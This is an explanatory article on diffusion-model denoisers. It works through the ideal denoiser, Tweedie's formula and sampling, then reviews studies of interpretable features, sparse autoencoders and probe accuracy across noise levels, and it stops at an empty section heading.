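# Whether early denoising steps in diffusion models learn reusable, interpretable representations

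## How a denoising network makes an image, and what "reusable" would mean

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps. At every step, the same neural network, the denoiser, takes a noisy image and estimates the clean image or, equivalently, the noise. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion work this way, and variants of the method produce audio, video and text. The mathematics of training and sampling is well developed, but much less is known about what the network computes internally, especially in the first steps, when its input looks like television static and its output is a featureless blur.

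Researchers who study those first steps want to know whether the network's internal signals already correspond to things a person could name, such as where a tree will stand, and whether the same signals can be used elsewhere. "Reusable" covers several claims. One is true of nearly every diffusion model by construction, and testing the others requires quite different kinds of experiments.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

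Training starts from a clean image x, which the computer stores as a long list of pixel values. The training program draws a noise image n of the same size, taking each entry independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds the two:

y = x + n

The number σ is the noise level. A small σ leaves a slightly grainy picture, and a large one swamps it. The network D takes y and σ and returns an image. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average of

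‖D(y; σ) − x‖²

as small as possible over many clean images, noise draws and noise levels. The double bars mean that one subtracts the two images pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up.

Squared error has a well-known consequence: the output that minimises it is the conditional mean, E[x | y], which is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability given y. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, wrote this average out for a finite training set x₁, …, x_M:

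D(y; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

When σ is large, all the weights are nearly equal and the formula returns roughly the mean of the whole dataset. Karras and colleagues computed it for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs, and found that the results approached that mean as the noise rose. When σ is small, the nearest training image gets almost all the weight. A sampler that used the exact formula would therefore produce only training images, so a model that makes new pictures has to depart from the formula somewhere.

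The denoiser has a second use because of an identity that statisticians call Tweedie's formula. Let p(y; σ) be the probability density of noisy images at level σ. Its score, ∇ log p(y; σ), is a vector with one entry per pixel, and it points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest. For the ideal denoiser, Tweedie's formula reads

D(y; σ) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y; σ)

The proof for a finite dataset starts from the density p, which is an average of bell curves, one around each training image. The gradient of the curve around xᵢ is that curve times (xᵢ − y)/σ². Averaging these gradients gives the gradient of p, and dividing by p gives the gradient of log p, which equals (D(y; σ) − y)/σ². Rearranging gives the formula. This identity is also called the Eddington–Tweedie formula or Masreliez's theorem, and both names appear in *Tweedie's Formulae and Diffusion Generative Models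 Beyond Gaussian* (2026). A network trained only to remove noise therefore also estimates the score at every noise level, and the score is all that a sampler needs.

Many networks output the noise instead of the clean image. Subtracting either from y gives the other, but predicting the noise is a different task from predicting the image when the noise level is high. Karras and colleagues point out that a noise-predicting network at large σ has to cancel the existing noise exactly, and that σ multiplies any error it makes. Their own design adds a copy of the noisy input, scaled by σ_d²/(σ² + σ_d²), to the network's output, where σ_d is the standard deviation of the clean data. That factor is close to 0 at high noise, so the network has to supply the clean image, and close to 1 at low noise, where the network has to supply the correction that removes the remaining noise. So when researchers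 compare activations (the numbers that a layer computes) between early and late steps, the network's target has changed in between.

Training effort also varies with the noise level. Karras and colleagues found that training could reduce the error substantially only at intermediate levels, so they drew ln σ from a normal distribution with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2. Under that recipe, about 6 training examples in 100 have σ above 2, and fewer than 2 in 1,000 have σ above 10. Sampling begins at σ = 80, so the network gets little training at the noise levels used at the very start of generation.

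### The sampling loop

In its simplest deterministic version, with time set equal to the noise level, generation runs as follows.

1. Choose a falling list of noise levels, σ₀ > σ₁ > … > σ_N = 0. Karras and colleagues start at 80, for data with a standard deviation of 0.5.
2. Draw an image of pure noise with standard deviation σ₀ and call it y₀.
3. Run the denoiser on the current image yᵢ to get D(yᵢ; σᵢ).
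4. Move part of the way towards that output: yᵢ₊₁ = r·yᵢ + (1 − r)·D(yᵢ; σᵢ), where r = σᵢ₊₁/σᵢ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the noise level is 0, where the last move lands exactly on the denoiser's output.

The sampler that Karras and colleagues recommend runs the network a second time at almost every step as a correction, and it needs 35 network runs to make a CIFAR-10 image. Stochastic samplers also add fresh noise during sampling, which helps correct earlier errors.

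A deterministic sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, so that noise and the prompt, if there is one, determine the finished image. An experiment on the first step can show how easily someone can read the outcome from the network's activations. With a stochastic sampler, noise added later can still change the image.

The denoising loop tends to settle large structures before small ones. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as refining coarse structure into fine detail.

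In what follows, "early" means near the start of generation, where the noise level is highest. Papers index time in opposite directions. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) explains that diffusion papers usually put clean data at time 0 and let time increase with the noise. Flow matching, a closely related method that trains a network to output a velocity from noise towards data, usually puts noise at time 0 and data at time 1. There are exceptions, such as *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (2025), which uses flow matching but puts pure noise at t = 1.

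Even when papers count time in the same direction, the same time index can mean different noise levels. If the noisy input is (1 − t)x + tn, where n has unit variance, dividing by 1 − t gives an effective noise level of σ = t/(1 − t), so t = 0.5 means σ = 1. In the variance-preserving schedule that Karras and colleagues tabulate from earlier work, t = 0.5 means σ of about 3.4. Converting every time index to σ removes the differences in both direction and scale.

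### A pixel with two possible values

Suppose an "image" is a single pixel that is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The weighted average above then has only two terms, and it simplifies to

D(y; σ) = tanh(y/σ²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, give the same estimate in the notation of signal-to-noise ratios. Karras and colleagues use the same pair of values to sketch how sampling paths bend.

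If the noisy observation is y = 1, the best possible output is tanh(0.25), about 0.24, at σ = 2, and tanh(4), about 0.999, at σ = 0.5. At σ = 2, a true value of −1 could easily have produced the same observation, so the average over the two possibilities, −1 and +1, lands near the middle. On a screen where −1 is black and +1 is white, 0.24 is a slightly light grey. An image made of such pixels looks blank, and more training would not sharpen it because the output is already optimal.

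Even a very noisy observation carries some information about the clean value. Guo and colleagues proved that this information grows with the signal-to-noise ratio at a rate equal to half the remaining squared error, which is positive as long as any error remains. For the pixel at σ = 2, the information is about 0.16 bits.

A sampler can turn a faint lean towards white into a nearly white pixel in two steps. Starting from y = 1 at σ = 2, where the denoiser's output is about 0.24, a step straight to σ = 0.5 gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.24, or about 0.43. The denoiser's output for 0.43 at σ = 0.5 is about 0.94, and the final step sets the pixel to that value.

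Larger structures can be recovered at higher noise levels. If 64 neighbouring pixels are known to share one value, the best output for each of them is tanh(64m/σ²), where m is their observed mean. With m = 1, this output is almost exactly 1 at σ = 2, and σ has to rise to 16 before it falls to the lone pixel's output at σ = 2. Neighbouring pixels in real images are not exactly equal, but they are correlated, which is one reason broad layout can emerge at noise levels that hide all detail.

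The output in this example, 0.24, rises steadily with y, so anyone who knows σ can recover y from it exactly, even though its low contrast makes it look blank. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) predicts an image's layout from activations at the first step, when the output shows no visible trace of that layout. But visual inspection is a weak test of what the output contains. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of predictor on the output and on the noisy input as well.

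### The networks

A U-Net is a convolutional denoiser with three parts: encoder blocks that shrink the image, a middle block that processes it at the lowest resolution, and decoder blocks that enlarge it again. Each block holds many channels, each a grid of numbers that responds to one kind of pattern at every location. Skip connections carry activations directly from each encoder block to the decoder block of the same resolution. Fine detail can therefore bypass the middle block, so that block's activations may not contain everything the output depends on.

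A diffusion transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes all the tokens through a stack of identical attention layers, where each token can use information from every other. No layer shrinks the image, so there is no bottleneck where researchers would naturally look for a compact summary, and they have to find the informative layers by trial.

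Latent diffusion runs the whole process on a compressed version of the image. A separate autoencoder first learns to shrink images to a small grid of numbers and to restore them. The denoiser works only on this grid, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the final grid into pixels. Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model that Tinaz and colleagues study, is a latent diffusion model with a U-Net as its denoiser. The formulas above still apply, with grid entries in place of pixels.

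In a text-conditioned denoiser, a language model turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and cross-attention layers let each image location use them. At the first step, the prompt is by far the clearest part of the network's input, so a feature that activates for "palm tree" at that point may reflect the words and carry little information about the picture.

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt. At each step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference. In the form that Tinaz and colleagues use, with ε for the network's noise estimate and ω for the guidance strength, the combined estimate is

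ε(y, c) + ω[ε(y, c) − ε(y, ∅)]

Each step therefore produces two sets of activations, and a study has to specify which it analysed. Tinaz and colleagues stored both but focused on those from the run with the prompt.

### Features, probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction in activation space, or a single channel, that responds to a recognisable property of the data. A direction's response at one image location is how far the activation vector there extends along that direction.

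A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a location will belong to a car. A successful probe shows that the activations hold this information in an accessible form, but later layers may not use it.

An intervention directly tests whether the network uses a feature. The researcher changes an activation during generation, lets the sampler finish and checks whether the image changes as predicted. The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the feature's direction f to the activation a at each location, giving a + βf, where β sets the strength. Tinaz and colleagues likewise treat the match between features and image regions as correlation and rely on interventions for causal claims.

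Single channels often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction, and gets away with it because few properties are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Given an activation vector a with d entries, the TopK version that Tinaz and colleagues use computes

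z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(a − b)))

â = W_dec z + b

The matrix W_enc turns the activation into a much longer list of scores, ReLU replaces negative scores with 0, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to 0. With k = 2, the scores (0.9, 0.1, 2.0, −0.5) become (0.9, 0, 2.0, 0). The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of k columns of W_dec, each scaled by its score, plus a shared offset b. Training adjusts both matrices and b to bring the reconstruction â close to a. The columns of W_dec are the candidate features, and together they make up the dictionary. The procedure doesn't guarantee that a column means anything to a person, and labelling the columns is a separate step that introduces its own errors.

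### What "reusable" could mean

**Diffusion models use the same weights at every denoising step by design.** *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) explains that one could train a separate denoiser for each noise level σ, but diffusion models instead use one network that receives σ as an input. This saves a great deal of computation, but it doesn't show that different steps share features. The network can in principle route high-noise and low-noise inputs through largely separate sets of channels, which would make it effectively two denoisers. This could happen even if σ were not an input, since the amount of noise is usually clear from the image itself.

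**The same features are active at different steps.** Testing this requires activations from several noise levels, and the choice of dictionary can determine the result. Tinaz and colleagues train separate autoencoders for different time steps, so feature 17 at one step is unrelated to feature 17 at another until someone matches them. A single autoencoder trained on all steps, an approach they attribute to Cywiński and Deja, uses the same features at every step, but it may merge directions that are similar but distinct. With either approach, a researcher can count the active features that two steps share. Two sets of 20 features with 10 in common have a Jaccard overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. Some features are active for almost every image, so this overlap has to be compared with the overlap between different images at the same two noise levels. Only the excess over that baseline is evidence that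 the network represents this image in the same way early and late.

The source of the noise also matters. *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli, 2025) adds different amounts of noise to one fixed image and reports that the direction of the average code in the middle block stays fairly stable across noise levels. During generation, however, the image is still taking shape, so a feature may switch off because the content changed. The most demanding test is to push the activations along the same direction at an early step and at a late one. If the feature has kept its meaning, both interventions should change the same property of the image.

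"Reusable" can mean that networks trained on different data learn the same thing, either the same function or the same features. To compare functions, researchers train two networks on image sets with no images in common, feed both the same noise and compare the outputs. Agreement at low noise would be informative, because a network that learned the exact optimal denoiser for its finite training set would pull its outputs towards its own training images. Agreement at high noise is much less informative, because the ideal output there is close to the mean of the training data, and two large samples from one source have almost the same mean. Any two competent networks will therefore agree. To support a claim about early steps, which run at high noise, researchers have to measure agreement in what remains after subtracting the mean.

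Two networks that produce the same outputs don't necessarily share features, since they can compute those outputs in different ways internally. Matching them channel by channel isn't enough to test for shared features, because channel order is arbitrary and one network may spread over several channels what another keeps in one. The comparison therefore needs a method for aligning the two activation spaces, a check of the alignment on images not used to fit it, and a control, such as an untrained network, to show how much agreement the method finds when there are no learned features to match.

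**The features serve a new task.** Kadkhodaie and colleagues cite earlier work that uses a denoiser's activations to classify or segment images, with considerable success. Such a claim needs a score on images that the probe was not trained on, and comparison scores from the same probe trained on raw pixels and on the activations of an untrained network of the same shape. A claim about early steps also needs the noise level at which the activations were extracted, because researchers can extract features after adding very little noise, and good results at low noise do not carry over to high noise.

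## What an image denoiser encodes in its middle layers

A text prompt makes it hard to tell what a denoiser has learned about pictures, because an active feature may only reflect the words. Kadkhodaie and colleagues avoided this problem by training a U-Net on images alone. They used ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs of objects, animals and scenes, shrunk to 64×64 pixels and without labels. The network doesn't receive the noise level either, so it has to estimate from the image how much noise to remove. If its activations differ between dogs and lattices, that difference arose from learning to remove noise.

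The network is small, with about 13 million weights and no attention layers. Its three encoder blocks have 64, 128 and 256 channels, and the middle block has 512. The grid shrinks after each encoder block, from 64×64 at the input to 8×8 at the middle block, and three decoder blocks then enlarge it again. Each location in the middle block's output depends on a patch of the input 84 pixels wide, wider than the whole image, so a single location can respond to the layout of an entire scene.

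Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained more at low noise because the error there took longer to level off. They drew σ with a probability density proportional to 1/√σ, so if the range of σ starts at 0, half of the training examples fall in its lowest quarter. Like the recipe of Karras and colleagues, this gives relatively little training to the high noise levels of the earliest denoising steps.

### One average per channel

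For each image, the middle block produces 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, more than the 12,288 in the image itself. Kadkhodaie and colleagues reduced them to 512 by averaging each channel over its grid. If a channel responds to dog faces, and its activation is 2 at four of the 64 locations and 0 at the others, its average is 8/64 = 0.125 wherever those four locations are. Each layer ends with a ReLU, so no activation is negative, and an average of 0 means the channel's pattern appears nowhere.

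The averaged activations can still carry some information about where large structures are, because this network's convolutions fill in values beyond the edge of the grid with zeros. Activations near an edge therefore differ from those in the centre, and each further layer spreads the difference one cell inwards. After the middle block's three layers on an 8×8 grid, only the four central cells are unaffected, even without counting edge effects from the encoder.

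To measure how concentrated these vectors are, Kadkhodaie and colleagues used the participation ratio. For a vector a with d entries, none of them negative, it is

PR(a) = (a₁ + … + a_d)² / (d · (a₁² + … + a_d²))

Three vectors of length 4 show how it behaves:

- (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 4² / (4 × 4) = 1.
- (3, 1, 0, 0) gives 4² / (4 × 10) = 0.4.
- (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1² / (4 × 1) = 0.25.

Multiplying the ratio by d gives a rough count of the active channels, here 4, 1.6 and 1. A low ratio means a sparse vector, in which a few entries make up most of the total. The other entries need not be 0, since (10, 1, 1, 1) scores about 0.41, almost the same as (3, 1, 0, 0). In the middle block's output the ratio is roughly 0.2 to 0.3, equivalent to 100 to 150 active channels out of 512 for any one image.

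### Where the network removes noise

Denoising methods from before deep learning show why sparsity is worth measuring. They transform the noisy picture into coefficients, which concentrates the image in a few large values and leaves the noise spread over all of them. They then delete the small coefficients and transform back. Suppose a picture's coefficients are (8, 0, 0, 0) and noise turns them into (8.6, −0.7, 0.4, −1.1). Deleting every coefficient smaller than 2 in size leaves (8.6, 0, 0, 0), and the squared error falls from 2.22 to 0.36. If the picture's coefficients had been (4, 4, 4, 4), the same rule would have kept all four and all of the noise.

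Kadkhodaie and colleagues reasoned that a neural denoiser should likewise become sparser wherever it removes noise. They compared the participation ratio at the input and output of each block. The ratio rose in the encoder blocks, meaning that activity spread over more channels, and fell in the middle and decoder blocks. They concluded that the encoder separates image structure from noise without removing much of either, and that the middle block starts to suppress the channels that mostly carry noise. In their account, each decoder block then cleans the detailed activations from its skip connection, using the cleaned activations from below as a guide.

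The evidence for that conclusion is a resemblance to older methods and a summary statistic. A researcher could test it more directly by switching the suppressed channels back on and checking whether noise returns to the output.

### How the code changes with noise

For each image and noise level, Kadkhodaie and colleagues averaged the 512 numbers again, this time over many draws of the noise, to get the image's code, φ. They then compared codes with the one at σ = 0.5 using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. This comparison is the basis for the earlier observation that the code's direction stays fairly stable. The direction was most stable in the middle block. More noise mainly made that block's code longer, so the code's length tracks the amount of noise and its direction tracks the image.

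There are two reasons to read this result cautiously. The code of a single noisy image varies between noise draws, especially at high noise, and averaging over draws removes that variation, but a sampler has only one noisy image at each step. Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the largest channels. The vectors (10, 10, 1, 0) and (10, 10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, even though their small active channels differ. As with feature overlap, the result needs to be compared with a baseline from different images.

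As σ approaches 0, the code shrinks towards zero. This network is trained to predict the noise, so when there is no noise to remove, the correct output is zero. The middle block of this U-Net is therefore a poor place to look for features in the last steps of generation.

### Rebuilding images from the code

A code of 512 numbers can't determine 12,288 pixel values, so many images share each code. Kadkhodaie and colleagues wrote an algorithm that generates images sharing the code of a chosen target image. It alternates ordinary denoising with a correction that moves the sample's code towards the target's. Comparing the generated images shows what the code preserves and what can vary.

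1. Choose a target image, and start the sample as pure noise.
2. Add noise to the target at the sample's current noise level, and compute the code of the noisy target and the code of the sample.
3. Measure the squared distance between the two codes, L = ‖φ(sample) − φ(target)‖².
4. Work out how each pixel of the sample affects L, by applying the chain rule backwards through the middle block and the encoder, and change the pixels so as to reduce L. Recompute and repeat until L stops falling.
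5. Run the whole network on the adjusted sample and remove part of the noise.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left.

The correction in step 4 steers the sample towards noisy images with the right code. It leaves the amount of noise essentially unchanged, as the researchers confirmed at several noise levels. Step 5 denoises the sample.

Eight samples generated from the code of one photograph resembled the photograph and each other but were not copies. Large structures stayed where they were in the photograph. Textures, small objects and other fine details were of the same kind but appeared in different places, which is consistent with averaging discarding the position of small patterns more thoroughly than the position of large ones. Some codes gave much more varied samples than others.

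To test the start of generation, Kadkhodaie and colleagues took samples of pure noise, matched their codes to those of several target images and ran the denoiser once. Large structures from each target appeared in the output, whereas the same noise produced quite different outputs without the matching. So at the first step, the large structures in the network's estimate change with the code. The experiment doesn't isolate the middle block, though, because matching the codes changes the pixels of the input, and those changes also reach the decoder through the skip connections. Overwriting the middle block's activations while leaving the input alone would separate the two routes.

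### Common channels and specialised channels

Kadkhodaie and colleagues then applied the participation ratio to each channel across the roughly 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. A channel that responds equally to every image scores 1, and one that responds equally to 1% of the images and not to the rest scores 0.01. The 512 channels split into a specialised group, active for a small fraction of images, and a common group, active for most.

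The images that activate a specialised channel most strongly usually have something obvious in common. One channel's top images showed rectangular lattices, and others' showed a bird on a branch, a cylindrical object filling the frame, or a dog's face. A single photograph containing people, repeating textures and left-right symmetry strongly activated channels whose top images featured those things. But lists of top images can make a channel look more consistent than it is, because they leave out the many images that activate it moderately, which may look less alike.

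The common channels are harder to interpret. They have larger activations and respond to a wider range of spatial frequencies and orientations. Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that they encode shared properties such as brightness and the overall structure of a scene. These channels are also the most stable as the noise level changes, which makes the earliest denoising steps difficult to interpret channel by channel.

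Each image activates most of the common channels but only a few specialised ones, so the codes occupy a collection of low-dimensional subspaces. For example, with one common channel and two specialised ones, the codes of one group of images might look like (c, a, 0) and those of another like (c, 0, b), so each group lies on its own plane in three-dimensional space. These channels come from a single training run, so they don't show whether a network trained on other photographs would develop matching ones.

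### What distance between codes measures

Images whose codes point in similar directions tend to look alike. The nearest neighbours of a butterfly photograph were other butterflies, and the nearest neighbours of an image of a tray of food were pictures of collections of similar objects. Neighbours chosen by comparing pixels did not share this resemblance.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also tested distance numerically. Each code φ defines a probability distribution p(x | φ) over the images that share it, from which the reconstruction algorithm draws its samples. A standard measure of how much two distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It can be written as an integral over noise levels of the squared difference between their scores, the vectors that a denoiser estimates. Adding the divergence in both directions gives

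d²(p₁, p₂) = ∫ ( E₁[‖s₁ − s₂‖²] + E₂[‖s₁ − s₂‖²] ) σ dσ

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores at noise level σ, E₁ and E₂ are averages over noisy images from each distribution, and the integral runs from 0 to infinity. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation s and means m₁ and m₂, the scores at level σ differ by (m₁ − m₂)/(s² + σ²), and the integral comes to (m₁ − m₂)²/s². For bell curves, then, the divergence is exactly proportional to the squared distance between the means.

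For codes, the researchers looked for constants A and B such that, for every pair of images,

A‖φ₁ − φ₂‖² ≤ d²(p₁, p₂) ≤ B‖φ₁ − φ₂‖²

On randomly chosen pairs, B/A was 2.9. If one pair of codes has 10 times the squared distance of another, its distributions therefore diverge at least 3.4 times as much. Distances in the code space thus reflect differences in what the network would generate. The bound was measured only on the sampled pairs, so it may not hold for unusual images.

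### Clusters that follow the scene more than the object

K-means divides points into a fixed number of groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues applied it to the codes of ImageNet images, the images in each group shared an overall look, which they call the "gist of the scene". One group held circular objects of many kinds, another athletes and dogs on grass, and another sea creatures against blue water. Dogs were grouped by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced rather than make. When K-means started from the centres of ImageNet's own object classes, the groups moved away from those classes and ended up similar to the scene-based ones. Clustering codes from different noise levels also gave similar groups, except at very low noise. This is better evidence than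 cosine similarity alone that the code keeps its content across noise levels.

They also report that cluster centres were at least two standard deviations apart, whereas the centres of the labelled classes overlapped much more. This comparison favours the clusters, because K-means chooses groups to be compact, while the labels existed beforehand. Cutting a bell curve at its mean produces two groups whose centres are about 2.6 within-group standard deviations apart, even though the data has no gap. So the separation doesn't show that images fall into natural kinds. The groups' contents and their persistence across starting points and noise levels are more informative.

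This grouping makes sense for a denoiser because squared error counts every pixel. Grass matters as much as the dog standing on it, and knowing the breed helps to predict very few pixels. A classifier benefits from representing the grass only if that helps to predict the label.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, worked out a version of this contrast mathematically. In their model, each training example consists of two patches. One patch holds a signal vector, μ₁ or μ₋₁, depending on the example's class. The other holds a random vector that belongs to the data but has nothing to do with the class. A classifier can fit its training examples either by learning the signal or by memorising each example's random patch. Which one happens depends on

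n · SNR², where SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ_ξ√d)

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of entries in a patch and σ_ξ is the standard deviation of the random entries, so SNR is the ratio of the signal's length to the typical length of the random patch. Han and colleagues proved that what a small two-layer classifier learns changes abruptly with n · SNR². Above one constant, it learns almost only the signal, and below another, it learns almost only the random patches. A similar network that they trained to predict noise learns both, in a ratio proportional to n · SNR².

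The difference comes from how much training amplifies a small lead. Early in training, each update to the denoiser adds a roughly constant amount to its alignment with the signal and with the random patches, whereas each update to the classifier multiplies its existing alignment. If two quantities grow by 1 and 2 per step, their ratio stays near 2. If they start equal and grow by 10% and 20% per step, their ratio is about 78 after 50 steps.

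With 30 examples and 1,000 entries per patch, signals of length 5 and 15 give n · SNR² values of 0.75 and 6.75. The classifier learned mostly the random patches when the signal was shorter and mostly the signal when it was longer, while the denoiser learned a mixture both times. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern on 100 handwritten digits, each paired with a patch of random noise. When they reduced the digits to a tenth of their contrast, the classifier relied mainly on the noise patch and the denoiser reconstructed both patches.

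Their result explains why a denoiser would keep information that isn't in any label, but it reveals little about the earliest steps. The proof excludes the extremes of the noise range and gives each noise level its own weights, whereas a real diffusion model shares weights across noise levels. It also requires d to exceed n⁷ times further factors. For 30 examples, n⁷ alone is about 22 billion, so the experiments with d = 1,000 are far outside the theorem's conditions.

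### Feature quality peaks at moderate noise

How much a denoiser's activations reveal about an image depends on how much noise the image contains. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured this with probes in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (2026, first presented at NeurIPS 2025). They added different amounts of noise to photographs, ran each noisy photograph through a trained denoiser once, and tested how well a probe could identify what the photograph showed.

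The accuracies in the table come from a U-Net that Karras and colleagues released for CIFAR-10, whose images fall into 10 classes. Accuracy rises slightly to a peak at σ = 0.06, then drops steeply. The last column comes from artificial data, which Li and colleagues used to explain the peak.

| Noise level σ | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Class ratio, artificial data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 93.7 | 24.9 |
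| 0.023 | 94.9 | 25.2 |
| 0.060 | 95.2 | 27.0 |
| 0.140 | 94.1 | 35.8 |
| 0.296 | 91.4 | 58.3 |
| 0.585 | 85.3 | 20.8 |
| 1.088 | 73.0 | 4.1 |
| 1.923 | 56.2 | 1.6 |

The artificial data consist of points near a few low-dimensional subspaces, one per class. To generate a point x, one picks a class k at random and computes

x = U_k a + δ Ũ_k e

The columns of U_k are the directions of class k, and the columns of Ũ_k are the directions of all the other classes. The vectors a and e contain standard normal numbers, and δ is a small constant such as 0.2. In the simplest case, with two classes and one direction each, points of class 1 lie along the horizontal axis and points of class 2 along the vertical axis, each with a small scatter in the other direction. The scatter stands for details that don't help identify the class, such as the background of a photograph.

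The data have a simple formula, so the ideal denoiser does too. For a point known to belong to class 1, it multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 1/(1 + σ²) and the vertical one by δ²/(δ² + σ²). With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, these factors are 0.92 and 0.31, so the denoiser shrinks the irrelevant vertical coordinate much more. When the class is uncertain, the denoiser averages the rules for the two classes, weighting each by the probability of its class given the noisy point.

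Li and colleagues score a representation by dividing the energy (average squared length) of its part along the true class's directions by the energy of everything else. They call this a signal-to-noise ratio, though "class ratio" is less ambiguous. Two extreme cases show why the ratio peaks.

- If the denoiser could always identify the class, the class ratio would be (δ² + σ²) / (δ⁴(1 + σ²)). For δ = 0.2, it would climb from 25 at zero noise towards 625, because more noise makes the denoiser discard more of the irrelevant scatter.
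- If the denoiser could never identify the class, it would shrink both coordinates equally, and the ratio would be (1 + σ²) / (δ² + σ²), which falls from 25 towards 1.

At low noise, the class is easy to identify and the ratio follows the rising curve. As the noise grows, points from different classes become indistinguishable and the ratio drops to the falling curve. In the table, the ratio reaches 58 at σ = 0.296, compared with about 73 if the class were known with certainty.

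The peak remained after several changes to the artificial data. When the two subspaces met at 30 degrees instead of 90, it was lower but stayed at the same noise level. When one class had ten directions and the other two, the larger class peaked at a higher noise level. When Li and colleagues moved the class centres far apart, however, the peak disappeared, and accuracy only fell as the noise grew. The explanation therefore applies to classes that overlap around a common centre, and real photographs may be a mixture of both.

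Accuracy falls at high noise levels partly because noisy photographs are harder to classify. But Li and colleagues also fed the networks clean photographs while varying the noise-level input, σ, and accuracy still rose and then fell as σ increased. So the noise-level input alone makes the network discard detail and, beyond some point, information about the class. The result is harder to interpret at high σ because the networks were never trained on clean photographs paired with high noise levels.

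### Memorisation removes the peak

Networks that memorise their training images lack the rise in accuracy at low noise. Li and colleagues trained U-Nets on subsets of CIFAR-10 ranging from 256 to 32,768 images. Networks trained on enough images to generate new ones had peak accuracy at moderate noise. With fewer images, the peak flattened until accuracy only declined as σ grew.

The same change occurred within a single training run. The accuracy curve of a U-Net with 4,096 training images had a clear peak until the network had processed about 7.5 million images, counting repeats. By 15 million, the peak had disappeared and the network had started to replicate training photographs. Runs on photographs of pets and on a set of small ImageNet pictures showed the same pattern. The best probe accuracy across noise levels also declined as the quality of generated images worsened, so Li and colleagues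 suggest that developers could use this accuracy to decide when to stop training.

A memorising denoiser treats its training images as isolated points, much like the artificial classes with widely separated centres, which may be why both lack a peak. Whatever the reason, the two curves differ at low noise, in the rising part, so a developer using this test learns about the late steps of generation and very little about the first ones.

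### One shared network or ten separate ones

Li and colleagues also tested whether sharing one set of weights across noise levels helps. They trained ten denoising autoencoders, each at a single noise level between 0.002 and 3.257, and compared them with one diffusion model that handled every level. The probes did better on the diffusion model's activations at every level, and the gap was widest at low noise. A network trained only at low noise can nearly copy its input without having to recognise anything in it.

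In a separate test, an autoencoder trained only at σ = 0.002 reached a probe accuracy of 32.3% on CIFAR-10. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, raised this to at most 38.1%. Scaling the inputs, outputs and loss as Karras and colleagues recommend gave 49.2%, and training on three noise levels at once (0.002, 0.012 and 0.102) gave 58.6%. Training on more than one noise level therefore considerably improved the network's low-noise features.

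This is evidence that what the network learns at one noise level can help it at another. It does not cover the early denoising steps, because the highest of the three noise levels is only 0.102. It also does not show that the same features are active at different levels, since training at higher noise could improve the low-noise features without the levels sharing any.

Activations at different noise levels seem to contain partly different information. For a U-Net trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained five probes, one at the best noise level and two on each side of it, and averaged their predictions. Accuracy on a set of ImageNet classes rose from 67.2% to 72.0%. With a diffusion transformer, it rose only from 77.6% to 78.4%, but it rose from 47.3% to 56.3% when 80% of the probes' training labels were wrong. Averaging would help somewhat even if all five probes used the same features,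 since their random errors partly cancel, so the gains don't precisely measure how much the levels differ.

### What the probes imply for the earliest steps

The noise levels in the CIFAR-10 experiments above stop at 1.923, far below the level of 80 at which Karras and colleagues start generating images. In their 18-step schedule for CIFAR-10, nine steps take place before the noise falls to 1.923. Li and colleagues tested higher noise levels with DiT-XL/2, a transformer that works on compressed images. On miniImageNet, which has 100 classes, its probe accuracy peaked at 76.1% near σ = 0.2, then fell to 29.3% at σ = 2.0 and 7.8% at σ = 6.1. Random guessing would score 1%, so a little information about the class remains even at σ = 6.1.

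A probe's low accuracy at high noise may come from weak features in the network or from the noise itself, which destroys information that no probe can recover. To find out how much the network itself loses, one would need to compare the probe with the best possible classifier of the noisy images, or at least with a strong classifier trained on them directly.

Class labels are also a poor target for this purpose. The codes that Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied group pictures by layout, pose and background, the properties that remain recoverable at high noise. A network could represent the horizon's position very well at the first step and still fail to identify a dog's breed. Probes for layout, such as where the main object is or which regions are sky, would be a fairer test.

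These measurements also were not taken during actual image generation. Li and colleagues add noise to existing photographs, so the probe's predictions can be checked against a correct answer. At the first step of generation there is no photograph yet. To test what the network represents at that step, one would need to record its activations during generation and check how well they predict the finished image.

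## Turning activations into named features

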